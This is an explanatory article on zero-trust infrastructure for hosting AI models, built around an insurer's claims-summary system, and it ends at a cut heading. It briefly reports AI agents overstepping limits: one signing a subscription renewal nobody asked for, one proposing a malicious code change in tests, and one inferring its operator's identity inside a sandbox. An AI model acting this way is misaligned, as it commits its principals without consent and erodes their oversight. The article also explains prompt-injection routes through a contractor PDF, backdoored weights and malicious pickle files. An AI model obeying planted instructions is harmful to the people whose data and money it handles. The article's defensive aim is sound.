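# Zero-trust infrastructure for hosting AI models in production

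## What zero trust means and what a production AI system contains

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which no user, program or machine gets access just because of its location on a network. Every request for a file, database or service must pass a policy check, whether it comes from the public internet or the next rack in the same data centre. Organisations that run AI models for real users can apply it to the files that store the model, the servers that run it, the documents it reads and the tools it uses.

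### The perimeter model and NIST's alternative

In the older perimeter model, an organisation puts a firewall between its own network and the rest of the world, makes people log in at the edge, and trusts whatever is inside. The standard account of zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It gives two reasons why the perimeter model stopped working. First, organisations no longer have a single edge to defend, because staff work from home and much of their software runs in somebody else's cloud. Second, a firewall does little about an attacker who is already past it. An intruder with a single phished password can go on to other machines and accounts with little to stop them, which is called lateral movement. This problem has become more urgent. Eddy (2026), in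 *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reported in December that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had issued new defensive guidance as AI-driven attacks became more pervasive.

The idea behind zero trust is older than the name. In 2004, an industry group called the Jericho Forum publicised the case against relying on a network edge, and John Kindervag later coined "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester.

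Rose and colleagues start from the assumption that an attacker is already on the network, and that the organisation's own network deserves no more trust than anyone else's. Seven tenets follow. In plain words:

1. Everything that holds data or does computing counts as a resource to protect, including employees' own devices if they can reach company systems.
2. All communication needs protection against reading and tampering, and proof of its source, on the internal network as much as outside it.
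3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the fewest privileges that will do the job. Getting into one system opens no other.
4. The decision depends on current circumstances as well as fixed rules: who is asking, from what software and device, at what hour, and whether this is normal behaviour for them.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of its machines and may refuse connections from one that is unpatched or subverted.
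6. Checks happen before access and go on happening during it, so a session can lose its permission halfway through.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its machines, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the policy.

Rose and colleagues call these an ideal and concede that an organisation may not achieve all of them in pure form. Their 2020 text is still in use. ForkLog reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, based its guide *Zero Trust for AI agents* partly on that text and partly on implementation guidelines that the US National Security Agency (NSA) began releasing in 2026.

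The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point, located in the request's path, carries out the decision. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine and a policy administrator. The engine checks the request against the rules, using identity records, the state of the device, past behaviour and reports of current attacks, and logs whether the request is approved or denied. The administrator then signals the enforcement point to open or close the connection, and issues any credential the session needs.

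Rose and colleagues call the area behind the enforcement point an implicit trust zone. They compare it to an airport, where passengers pass through one security checkpoint and everyone near the gates is then trusted. A checkpoint cannot apply policy to anything that happens beyond it, so most practical zero-trust advice amounts to moving checkpoints closer to the resources to shrink the area behind each one.

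The tenets cover work inside an organisation or with its partners, a limit that matters for AI services. Rose and colleagues state that the tenets do not directly apply to a public resource that needs no login. A company can't inspect an anonymous user's laptop. Registered customers fall in between, since the company can require a second login factor but has little control over their machines.

### The parts of a serving system

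Inference means running a trained model on an input to produce an output. A production system needs many other components to support inference, and an attacker could gain something different from each.

| Part | What it does | What an attacker would want from it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights store | Holds the weights, the numbers learned in training | A copy, since whoever has the weights can run the model |
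| Model registry | Records which model version the servers should load | The chance to substitute an altered version |
| Inference server | Loads the weights onto GPUs and performs inference | Free computing, other users' prompts, control of the running model |
| Gateway | Takes in all requests, and can check, limit and log them | Valid keys, or a route around it |
| Retrieval store | Supplies documents that the system adds to the prompt | The documents, or a way to plant one |
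| Agent tools | Let an agent (a model connected to tools) take actions, such as running code | Actions carried out with the agent's permissions |
| Logs | Keep requests, answers and access decisions | Everything the users typed, and a map of the system |

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of the security of hosted language models. In one, a team recovered the weights of a layer of OpenAI's production models for less than $20, using only the probabilities that the public interface returned with its answers. Providers have since restricted that feature. In another, adding just five malicious texts per target question to a store of millions of documents made the model give the attacker's answer about 90% of the time.

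Logs are easy to overlook as a target because they feel like part of the defence. Rose and colleagues warn that an attacker who gains access to stored traffic or the tool that holds the access policies can learn which accounts are the most valuable to compromise.

### One request at an insurer

Suppose an insurer wants summaries of its claims files. It runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on GPUs rented from a cloud company. The inference server is vLLM, an open-source program. A retrieval store holds policy documents and earlier claims, and one agent can write and run code, mostly to add up invoices. A claims handler opens a file about a flooded kitchen, attaches a PDF from the repair contractor, and asks for a summary with the total cost.

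The claims application passes the request to the gateway, in many set-ups with one API key for all the handlers. The first assumption is that whoever is using the application is entitled to use it. Because the key identifies the application and not the person, a request from a stolen session looks the same as a request from the handler.

Next the gateway forwards the request to the inference server, which is assumed to be reachable only through the gateway. According to vLLM's *Security* page, the server's own API key protects only addresses with certain prefixes, such as /v1. Anyone who can reach the server can use /invocations to run the same inference without a key, /pause to stop the service, or /update_weights to alter the model. The page recommends putting a reverse proxy in front of the server to forward only the kinds of request on an approved list. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*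 gives similar advice for another inference server, leaving encryption and user authorisation to a proxy. This division of labour is reasonable, but it makes the server's security depend heavily on the proxy.

The application also looks up the customer's policy and some similar claims, often through a service account that can read every claim, whoever is asking. It then joins these documents, the contractor's PDF and the handler's question into one prompt. This assumes that the documents are only data. Zhou and colleagues identify five trust boundaries in a hosted model, and the one inside the prompt is unusual in having no enforcement point in current models. The developer's instructions, the handler's question and the contractor's text are all tokens in the same sequence. In NIST's terms, the prompt is an implicit trust zone, even though it contains a document from an outsider.

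The rented machines involve several more assumptions. If the model needs more than one machine, the traffic between them is unencrypted by default, and the PyTorch component that handles much of it accepts connections from anywhere without checks. vLLM loads its cache files without verifying them, although some of the formats can execute code. When Ray, a framework for spreading work across machines, runs the cluster, vLLM treats the whole cluster as a single trust domain and by default copies nearly all the main process's environment variables to every worker, including any cloud storage keys. The cloud company owns the hardware and could in principle read its memory. The server also loads its weights at start-up on the assumption that the file is the one the publisher released.

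To get the total, the agent writes a short Python script and runs it. vLLM's demonstration tool for running such scripts uses a Docker container, which packages a program apart from its host. The container has no network isolation by default, so it may be able to reach the internal network and the cloud's metadata service, an internal address from which a rented machine can often obtain its own credentials.

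Finally, the system returns the summary to the handler and logs the whole exchange. The logs now contain much of the same data as the claims database, on the assumption that everyone who can read them could also have read the claim.

Each of these assumptions is defensible on its own, but together they let an attacker get from the contractor's invoice to the model without stealing a password. Hidden text in the PDF steers the agent's script, the script runs in a container that can reach the internal network, and the inference server on that network accepts control commands without a key. Zhou and colleagues argue more generally that testing a defence at only one boundary gives little assurance about the composed system, which seems to be the best reason to examine the whole route before debating any one control.

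### Five threats

Four of the five main threats to such a system appear, under various names, in Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, a catalogue of fifteen AI risks. The fifth, stolen credentials, is older than AI. Zero trust limits what a thief can do with them, since an account that doesn't need the payments database can't open it. But Rose and colleagues acknowledge that a thief with valid credentials may reach whatever the account could reach. They add that software agents often authenticate with just an API key where a person would need a second factor.

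The next risk is theft of the model's weights, or "model exfiltration", which Google Cloud defines as the unauthorised appropriation of a model, to replicate what it does or to extract intellectual property. For a laboratory with a secret model, this may be the worst outcome on the list. It matters less for the insurer's base model, which is already public. But if the insurer fine-tunes that model on past claims, the resulting file is worth protecting because the claims data could be extracted from it. Zhou and colleagues judge small, repetitive fine-tuning sets to be at greater risk of extraction than a model's original training data.

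A tampered model file can run hostile code when the server loads it. One scan of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, found 91 malicious models of this kind. A tampered file can also load normally but contain a backdoor, a learned behaviour that a particular input triggers. Google warns that tampering with the source code or deployment tools can change a model's behaviour just as drastically.

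In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, as with the contractor's PDF. Newer models resist this much better than older ones. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on one red-teaming benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The higher rate is a lot for an insurer that reads thousands of strangers' documents a week.

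The last threat is a model that acts outside its task with no attacker involved. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) calls this a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task, or the operator's ability to oversee it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the actions, which separates a control incident from prompt injection. The practices are mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents, though the agencies note that they may apply to deployers too. In a real case from July 2026, an agent under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed a malicious change to a public software project.

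### Ad hoc and engineered sandboxes

The container in which the insurer's agent runs its script is a sandbox, but the word covers very different things. A sandbox is an environment that should limit what the code inside it can reach. An ad hoc sandbox is one that somebody assembles for a single job and whose isolation they simply assume: nobody enforces it independently, tests it or monitors it. vLLM's demonstration tool becomes an ad hoc sandbox as soon as the insurer puts it into production unchanged. The container does restrict something, but nobody at the insurer has established what. (vLLM's developers call the tool a reference implementation and suggest a stricter one for production.)

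*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) offers a useful definition of the engineered kind, written for test environments but applicable well enough here. It requires explicit mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. The paper's formal model has eight parts: the system inside, a model of its surroundings, the boundary, the inputs that the operator can vary, the monitoring, the means of intervening, the preserved evidence and a record of the remaining risk. The insurer's container has a program inside it, surroundings of a kind and some sort of boundary. It has no monitoring, no means of intervening and little or no preserved evidence, and nobody has recorded the remaining risk.

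A sandbox also works as a boundary only "if all relevant effects are mediated", according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). One that restricts file access but not network access does not meet this condition.

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* is a set of sandboxes for testing agents. Its protocol grades isolation on three axes: which tools the model can use, how well the host machine is protected from escape, and what the network lets through. The model runs outside the sandbox, and only the commands it requests run inside. Even careful isolation needs testing. AISI cut an agent off from all external networks, except for some internal proxies to language models, and asked it to explore. The agent identified the institute from domain names in the network settings and certificates, and inferred the operator's full name.

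### Four views of what matters most

There are four views of where the main effort should go. The first emphasises identity. If every person has a verified identity and every running program has a cryptographic one (a workload identity), and the system checks it on each request, an intruder can reach little. The second emphasises protection on rented machines, using hardware that keeps memory unreadable to the machine's owner, with remote attestation, a signed hardware report of which software is running, as proof. Supporters of the third view, containment, expect that an intruder or the model will eventually cause a problem inside the system, so they concentrate on sandboxes and on limiting egress, the traffic that leaves an environment. Supporters of the fourth cite a warning in Anthropic's guide that traditional access controls won't stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately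 holds, and conclude that somebody has to watch what the model does.

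## Checking every caller and every request

Security architects who put identity first would start by giving each person and each program separate credentials to replace the API key that all the insurer's claims handlers share.

*A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (NIST Special Publication 800-207A; Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023) applies this view to software made up of many small services, spread over an organisation's own machines and several clouds. It points out that firewall rules based on network addresses need constant changes because containers often move between machines, while an identity stays with the program wherever it runs. It recommends basing every access decision on the identities of users, services and devices, an approach it calls identity-based segmentation.

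OpenAI and Anthropic apply the same idea to agents. According to Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), Anthropic's guide puts identity first because without it an organisation can't enforce access, keep a meaningful audit trail or attribute an action to a particular agent. Pomerium sells access-control software, so it has an interest in that conclusion. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) treats agents as identifiable actors, distinct from the staff they work for. But OpenAI doesn't think identity is sufficient, and warns that no single layer of control can determine that an action is safe.

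### Mutual TLS between services

TLS is the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. Normally only the website proves who it is. In mutual TLS, both ends do. When the insurer's gateway connects to the inference server, four things happen:

1. The two sides agree on fresh encryption keys, so nobody else on the network can read what follows.
2. The server sends a certificate, in which an authority that both sides recognise vouches that a particular public key belongs to this server. It also signs part of the exchange with the matching private key. An impostor with a copy of the certificate can't do this.
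3. The gateway checks the signatures, the name and the expiry date, then sends its own certificate and signature.
4. The server makes the same checks on the gateway, and only then accepts requests.

Chandramouli and Butcher would prefer to repeat the check for every request, but they judge that this would slow applications too much. They settle for one check per connection and a limit on how long the connection can stay open. The limit is usually the certificate's lifetime and can be as short as 15 to 30 minutes.

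The services don't need to contain any of this code. In a service mesh, a small proxy runs beside each service and handles its connections, while other proxies control the traffic entering and leaving each cluster of machines. These proxies are the policy enforcement points. Chandramouli and Butcher require that no traffic can bypass them, that someone can verify how they work, and that they are independent of the application's code. This independence is especially useful with vLLM, because its own key check doesn't protect several control addresses.

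A proxy that has identified the caller can also limit what the caller does. In Chandramouli and Butcher's example, one service may only read from another, on a single port and under the path /public. The insurer could write a similar rule that lets the gateway send prompts to the inference server but lets nobody on the ordinary network use /update_weights. The agent's container would fail to connect because it has no certificate that this server accepts. That would block the last step in the route from the contractor's invoice to the model, provided the server accepts traffic only through its proxy.

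Chandramouli and Butcher call for five checks at run time: the system must encrypt the connection, authenticate the services, confirm that one service may call the other, authenticate the user, and confirm that the user may act on the particular record. The insurer's service account can read every claim regardless of which user is asking, so it fails the last check even if every connection uses mutual TLS.

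Another weakness is that gateways and load balancers often close one TLS session and open another, so the inference server sees the gateway's identity but not the agent's. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes this problem and proposes that the agent sign something in the request itself. One method is a proof token, a short-lived signed message tied to a single request, which shows that the sender holds the right private key however many proxies the request has passed through.

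### How a program gets an identity

Silverlock observes in *The Agent Access Model* that earlier zero-trust systems, such as Google's BeyondCorp, assumed a person at a device, acting at human speed. A person can carry a passkey from job to job, but an agent may exist only for the few minutes a task takes, so its identity has to be issued automatically.

Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload (a running program) that repeatedly queries a language model and calls tools. They would give each agent a single unique identifier. Their main example of a mature system for this is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. A SPIFFE identifier looks like a web address, with the name of the organisation's trust domain followed by a path. The insurer's could end in "claims/summary-agent".

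The identifier is a name that anyone could copy, so the agent also needs a credential that proves the name belongs to it. When the insurer's agent starts, a provisioning component gathers evidence about the new process, such as where it is running, how the platform has configured it and which software it contains. If the evidence matches the insurer's policy, the component issues a short-lived certificate or token with a new private key. The agent automatically gets a replacement before the credential expires. Each renewal allows the evidence to be checked again, so an agent on a machine that has since failed a security check can lose its identity within minutes or hours.

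With this arrangement, the agent's configuration doesn't need to contain a permanent password that an attacker could find. Kasselman and colleagues add that the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials. Instead, the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, attaches them to outgoing requests. A prompt injection can't make the model reveal a token that was never in its context. The insurer would also need to keep tokens out of the container where the model's scripts run, since a script can search files and environment variables.

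### Why a static API key fails

An API key is a long random string that proves to a service only that the caller has a copy. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. A static key doesn't identify the caller, has no cryptographic tie to a particular program, typically works for a long time, and is hard to replace. Anyone who finds one in an old log or a code repository can use it from any machine that can reach the service.

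Frequent key replacement used to be an acceptable safeguard. Anthropic warns in its guide, according to Pomerium, that attackers who use a model to search code will soon find any static keys and shared passwords. An organisation that still relies on scheduled key replacement should treat it as a known security gap.

### A token for one claim

The alternative is to issue a separate credential for each piece of work. OpenAI describes a two-stage system in which a task token records who asked for what, and the agent's software exchanges that token for narrower, short-lived credentials as needed. Kasselman and colleagues take many of the mechanisms for this from OAuth 2.0, the standard that already lets an app use part of someone's account without their password.

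For the flooded kitchen, which we can call claim 4417, the exchange could go like this:

1. The handler signs in with a passkey and asks for a summary. The claims application creates a task token that names the handler, the agent's runtime (the running program that does the work) and the purpose, which is to summarise claim 4417 and total its invoices.
2. The harness needs the claim file, so it sends the task token to an authorisation server and proves the agent's workload identity with its private key.
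3. The authorisation server, acting as the policy decision point, checks that the task covers this file and that the handler may read it. It returns an access token with five entries that matter here: the agent as the client, the handler as the person it acts for, the claims database as the only valid recipient, "read claim 4417" as the scope, and an expiry time five minutes away.
4. The harness presents the token to the claims database, which verifies the signature and all five entries before it releases the file.
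5. To look up the customer's policy, the harness goes back to the authorisation server and exchanges the task token for a different access token, which works only at the policy database.

Suppose the contractor's PDF steers the agent's script into searching its container, where a configuration mistake has left the access token. The script sends the token to an attacker. If it is a bearer token, which anyone holding it can use, the attacker can read claim 4417 until the token's five minutes are up. The token's scope doesn't allow the attacker to read claim 4418 or change anything in the file. The policy database and the weights store would refuse the token because it names a different recipient. The attacker also can't exchange it for a new one without the agent's private key. Stealing the insurer's old API key would have given the attacker access to everything the claims application could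 reach, for as long as the key lasted.

An attacker with a stolen five-minute token still has time to copy a file. In *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, Hardt (2026) argues that bearer tokens fail a test from Anthropic's guide, which is whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. A short lifetime only makes the theft less convenient. If the database also required a proof token with each request, the stolen access token would be useless without the agent's private key. Hardt's point seems right for anything as sensitive as an insurance claim, although every service that receives the token would have to support the extra step.

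Tokens can also leak deeper inside the system. The claims database may sit behind several services, and if each forwards the access token to the next, copies can end up in logs and crash dumps. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the first service exchange the access token for a transaction token, which is valid only for that transaction with those exact details. If the insurer later automated its payouts, a thief with a transaction token for a £3,000 payment couldn't use it to request £30,000 or to start another payment.

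The worst theft in this design would be of both the agent's private key and a live task token, because the thief could then impersonate the agent and obtain new access tokens for anything the task covers. Keeping the key in a dedicated security chip makes it harder to copy, but Kasselman and colleagues leave this optional.

### Withdrawing a credential already in use

Suppose the insurer notices the theft after one minute. Stopping the agent would not invalidate the token the attacker holds. OpenAI stresses that stopping a task and revoking its authority are separate operations. A token already issued to another service may remain valid after the task ends, and revoking a credential may not stop work already started with it.

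How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how the receiving service checks tokens. Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which the claims database can verify by itself using the issuer's signature. This is fast, but the signature remains valid after the issuer revokes the token. Alternatively, the database can query the authorisation server to check whether a token is still active. Revocation then takes effect at the next request, but the check requires an extra call and makes the database depend on that server.

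Kasselman and colleagues propose a third mechanism, in which the issuer broadcasts events such as "session revoked" through the OpenID Shared Signals Framework. Services that receive the event should end sessions, discard cached tokens and check the policy again before allowing more access. They must also stop relying on saved decisions, because a database that has stored the decision to let an agent read claim 4417 may not check the token again.

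To respond fully, the insurer would stop the agent, refuse it new credentials, notify every service that has accepted its tokens, and close its open connections. The last step is easy to forget, but with mutual TLS the proxies check identity only when a connection opens, so a revoked agent's connection could last another quarter of an hour if no one closed it. OpenAI would also have responders check that any work the agent passed to other systems has stopped.

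Short lifetimes reduce the damage when one of these steps fails, and Kasselman and colleagues describe them as an alternative to explicit revocation. Relying on expiry alone is reasonable for a token that only permits reading one claim, but it would be a poor defence for one that permits payments, because an attacker's software can make many payments in five minutes.

### Anthropic's three tiers

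Anthropic's guide grades controls in three tiers. Anthropic's announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, but Pomerium lists them as Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. The table below uses Pomerium's names because they also appear in a sentence Pomerium quotes from the guide.

| Control | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A cryptographic identity for each agent, and short-lived tokens | Managed certificates and mutual TLS | Keys in security hardware, and attestation |
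| Permissions | Fixed roles, with everything else denied | Rules that consider context, such as the time and the sensitivity of the data, and extra privileges that lapse after a task | A new decision at every action, and access that expires when the work is done |
| Isolation | Services that accept only named callers | A separate sandbox for each agent | Hardware-protected memory |

According to Pomerium, the Foundation tier is enough only for small teams, most organisations should aim for Enterprise, and Advanced is for regulated industries and others for whom a breach would be especially serious. The insurer's shared API key doesn't meet even the Foundation requirements. Anthropic expects today's Enterprise controls to become the minimum.

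The guide and NIST differ somewhat on how much to rely on identity. In Pomerium's account, Anthropic makes identity the primary means of isolation and treats network segmentation as a backstop, because an attacker will get through a network boundary if the services behind it accept any caller. Chandramouli and Butcher agree that network rules alone are insufficient, but conclude that organisations can't yet adopt policies based purely on identity, because some regulations, including the payment-card rules, still require network controls, a request's location can be useful evidence of risk, and consistent service names are hard to maintain across several clouds. They recommend a few fairly static network rules with detailed identity rules on top, and expect the combination to be more secure than either alone. This is probably the safer choice for the insurer, since a firewall rule still works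 when somebody makes a mistake in the identity policy.

### The state of the standards

The basic components are well established, but the standards for combining them in agents are still being developed. One of Kasselman's co-authors argues in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that the field has an "assembly gap", not a shortage of standards, because proposals for agent identity kept reinventing what OAuth and SPIFFE already do.

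At a June 2026 meeting of the OAuth working group, a participant counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months and called the number overwhelming, according to minutes from the IETF (2026). The draft by Kasselman and colleagues went to a different group, WIMSE, which works on identities for programs that operate across several systems. Reactions there were mostly favourable, but one supporter complained in June that the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards" and left the relation between WIMSE's own work and OAuth unclear, according to the IETF minutes. In July another participant opposed adopting the draft at that stage, arguing that it conflated definitions.

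WIMSE has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with the group's own version, which is still a working document and not a standard. Some of the specifications it relies on were also unfinished in July. According to IETF minutes, the workload credentials specification was in its final round of group review, the mutual TLS specification was stable and close to that stage, and the proof token specification had made little recent progress. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal from an author at Anthropic, extends the framework to platforms that host many agents for each customer. It gives every agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns.

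NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, it asked basic questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that also mentions a planned demonstration project. NIST's project page now invites comments on a rolling basis. NIST has also begun a series of posts on the subject. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), published in August, covers why agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. Guidance on tokens in general is further along. In September, NIST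 (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting them from misuse.

An organisation can therefore deploy mutual TLS and SPIFFE today with some confidence. If it builds its own format for task tokens, it should expect to change that format.

### When the right agent does the wrong thing

The main objection to the identity view is that a correctly authenticated agent can misuse its legitimate permissions. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and renews it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount are within its limits, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. Conventional software would have stopped at a case outside its rules, and an employee would have recognised a new commitment and referred it to somebody else.

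An attacker can cause the same problem without stealing credentials. Suppose the contractor's PDF contains hidden instructions to add £2,000 to the total. The agent returns the wrong number, but every identity check passes because the right agent is reading the right claim for the right handler. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, similarly explains unsanctioned actions by agents in AISI's tests, where the agents could do more than they had authority to do.

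OpenAI begins its reply by saying that "A runtime credential is not task authority". The credential establishes which program is running, while authority for the task depends on what the handler asked for. That authority should cover only the data, actions and time that the request needs. An agent authorised to summarise claim 4417 doesn't need a token for the payment system, and without one it can't pay anyone directly, even if it follows a hidden instruction to do so.

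When a task requires consequential actions, OpenAI adds an independent approval. For example, a coding agent can propose a fix but can't merge it. The limit should be close to the thing it protects, so the payment system itself would enforce a spending threshold, regardless of what the agent decides. OpenAI allows a second model to review doubtful cases and recommend escalation, but never as the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

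An approval also has to be hard for the agent to fake. Kasselman and colleagues say a click in the agent's own interface isn't enough. The authorisation server should contact the person separately, for example with a notification on their phone, and grant access only if they agree. They admit that the existing protocol for this suits requests made at the start of a task better than those that arise partway through. OpenAI would show the approver the proposed effect, the resource and the destination. A request such as "Pay £4,900 to this account for claim 4417" gives a handler details to check that "Allow access to Payments?" leaves out.

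agenticmesh, in *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*, would go further and require a short-lived grant for every privileged operation, such as running the tests in one code repository for the next five minutes. A separate program would check the grant and carry out the operation, so the agent would never call a sensitive system itself. If the agent delegated part of its work, the sub-agent would receive a narrower grant of its own. Delegation is a real weakness at present. A speaker at the July WIMSE meeting explained that sub-agents often use the identity of the agent that launched them, which makes all their requests look alike to the receiving service.

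I find this reply convincing for actions that are easy to name in advance, such as payments and deletions, but it works less well elsewhere. The inflated total, for instance, is within the scope of the task, and the handler who approves the payment may be relying on the summary that the attacker altered. Catching the inflated total requires comparing it with the invoice or detecting a hijacked agent from its behaviour.

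OpenAI notes that requiring approval before an agent sends a message also can't undo its earlier reading of sensitive data, or prevent disclosure by another permitted route. Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, such as access to customer records and the ability to send messages outside the company, so OpenAI recommends testing them in combination.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what the task includes. The handler's request is a sentence in English, and a person or program must turn it into a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues do not cover this step in their draft. If the insurer lets the model write the list after reading the contractor's PDF, the attacker can influence the permissions as well as the work. It would be safer for the claims application to set the permissions by task type before the agent opens any documents, although this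 suits routine summaries better than open-ended investigations.

Limits can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push staff towards less governed tools. For example, if an insurer requires approval for every lookup, its claims handlers may paste claims into a public chatbot instead.

Finally, all these checks run on computers that somebody else may control. The insurer rents its GPUs. An attacker with full control of a rented machine could copy an agent's private key from ordinary memory and then pass every identity check as that agent.

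## Protecting the model from the machine that runs it

Someone who controls the insurer's rented machine could copy the model's weights, prompts and private keys from its memory. The security engineers most worried about this want zero trust to cover the host, its operators and the model file it loads.

### Checking the model file

A model file is mostly numbers, but some formats can also contain a program. The best known is pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, which PyTorch long used for weights. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, which can call almost any function that Python can import. If an attacker adds an operating system command, it runs with the server's access as soon as the server loads the file. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (Campbell, 2026) cites malicious models on Hugging Face that worked this way.

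Unlike pickle, the safetensors format stores no instructions for the loader to run. A file starts with a short header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest is the weights themselves, so the loader only has to copy bytes into memory. PyTorch still supports pickle, but since version 2.6 its loader by default accepts only a limited set of instructions. This protection is somewhat weaker because it depends on the code that enforces the limit.

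A model download can contain unsafe code even if its weights are safe. Some downloads include Python files that define an unusual architecture, and an inference server will run them if its operator has turned on an option to trust remote code. The insurer should leave that option off or review those files as it would any other software.

None of this shows who made the file. For that, the publisher can sign it, and the insurer can check the signature before loading:

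1. The publisher computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and signs the list of hashes with a private key.
2. The publisher also signs a provenance record, which names the base model, the training data and the system that built the files. Campbell describes work by the G7 countries on a common format for such records, an "AI bill of materials".
3. Before any program opens the files, the insurer's model registry verifies both signatures with a public key it already trusts, recomputes the hashes and compares them.
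4. The registry compares the provenance record with the insurer's policy, which might accept only version 7 of the claims model, from the insurer's own fine-tuning system.
5. The inference server loads the same copy that the registry checked.

The order of the steps matters because opening a hostile pickle file runs its code. The last step can fail if the registry checks a file on shared storage and the server reads it again an hour later, because an intruder can swap the file in between. The policy also has to specify a model version, because an old model with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

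A valid signature shows which key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the model is safe. If an attacker slipped poisoned examples into the training data, the publisher would sign the backdoored model in good faith and it would pass all five steps. Campbell points out that examining a model's code can't verify its integrity, because the model learned its behaviour from data. Campbell also notes that ordinary validation measures performance and typically doesn't look for backdoors. A provenance record helps mostly after somebody discovers a poisoned data set, when the insurer can look up which of its models used it.

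### Why the CPU and the GPU both need protection

The insurer can encrypt the weights on disk and the prompts on the network, but the GPU has to compute on unencrypted data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists what is normally readable in the host's memory during inference: the prompt, the answer, the weights and the KV cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for the conversation so far. The operating system can read all of it, and so can the hypervisor, which divides a physical machine into virtual ones.

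In principle, cryptography could solve this by computing on data that stays encrypted. But according to *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential model serving, one system that does this produces about 0.2 tokens per second on a GPU. At that rate, a 400-token summary would take more than half an hour.

In a trusted execution environment, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a measurement of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

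*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) explains that an ordinary confidential virtual machine leaves GPU memory, including the model's weights, exposed to the hypervisor. Protecting only the GPU isn't enough either, because the CPU program that launches the GPU's work handles the plaintext and the weights, as Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains. Current designs therefore combine a confidential virtual machine with a GPU in confidential mode and encrypt the traffic between them.

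### From encrypted weights to a released key

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design for three parties who don't trust one another. The model owner fears that the infrastructure company will copy the weights, the infrastructure company fears that a tenant's code is malicious, and the data owner distrusts both. The design runs on Kubernetes, the standard system for managing containers, and gives each workload its own small virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* gives May 2026 as the general release date, lists supported GPUs including the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000, and states that production use requires a paid licence.

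The insurer could use it for the model it fine-tuned on past claims. Suppose it runs the key broker, the service that hands out decryption keys, in its own office:

1. The insurer encrypts the weights, uploads only the encrypted copy to the cloud, and leaves the key with the broker.
2. The cloud company starts a confidential virtual machine. The hardware measures the software as it loads, and the virtual machine downloads the insurer's container images into its protected memory, so the host never unpacks them.
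3. An attestation agent inside the virtual machine contacts the broker and asks to authenticate.
4. The agent collects signed reports from the CPU and the GPU and sends them to the broker. Each signature leads back to the chip's manufacturer.
5. The broker passes the reports to an attestation service, which checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of known-good values. It can delegate part of this to NVIDIA's or Intel's own verification service.
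6. If everything matches, the broker gives the agent a token. The agent uses the token to request the key for this model, and the broker delivers it to the virtual machine.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and loads them onto the GPU.

In NIST's terms, the attestation service is the policy decision point, the broker is the enforcement point, and the rented machine must pass verification like any other caller. If the cloud company changed the inference server to save every prompt to disk, the measurement would change and the broker would withhold the key. NVIDIA also puts a fixed policy inside the virtual machine to block unauthorised commands from the host, such as one that opens a shell in the container.

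The measurement covers the software loaded at launch, so it doesn't change if an attacker later takes over the inference server through a bug.

Every legitimate update changes the measurements, so someone also has to add the new values to the known-good list and remove the old ones. If the old values stay, an attacker can start a retired version with a known flaw, pass attestation and break in after the key arrives. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) calls this "bring your own vulnerable enclave" (an "enclave" is the protected environment).

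### Who keeps the key and who can read the code

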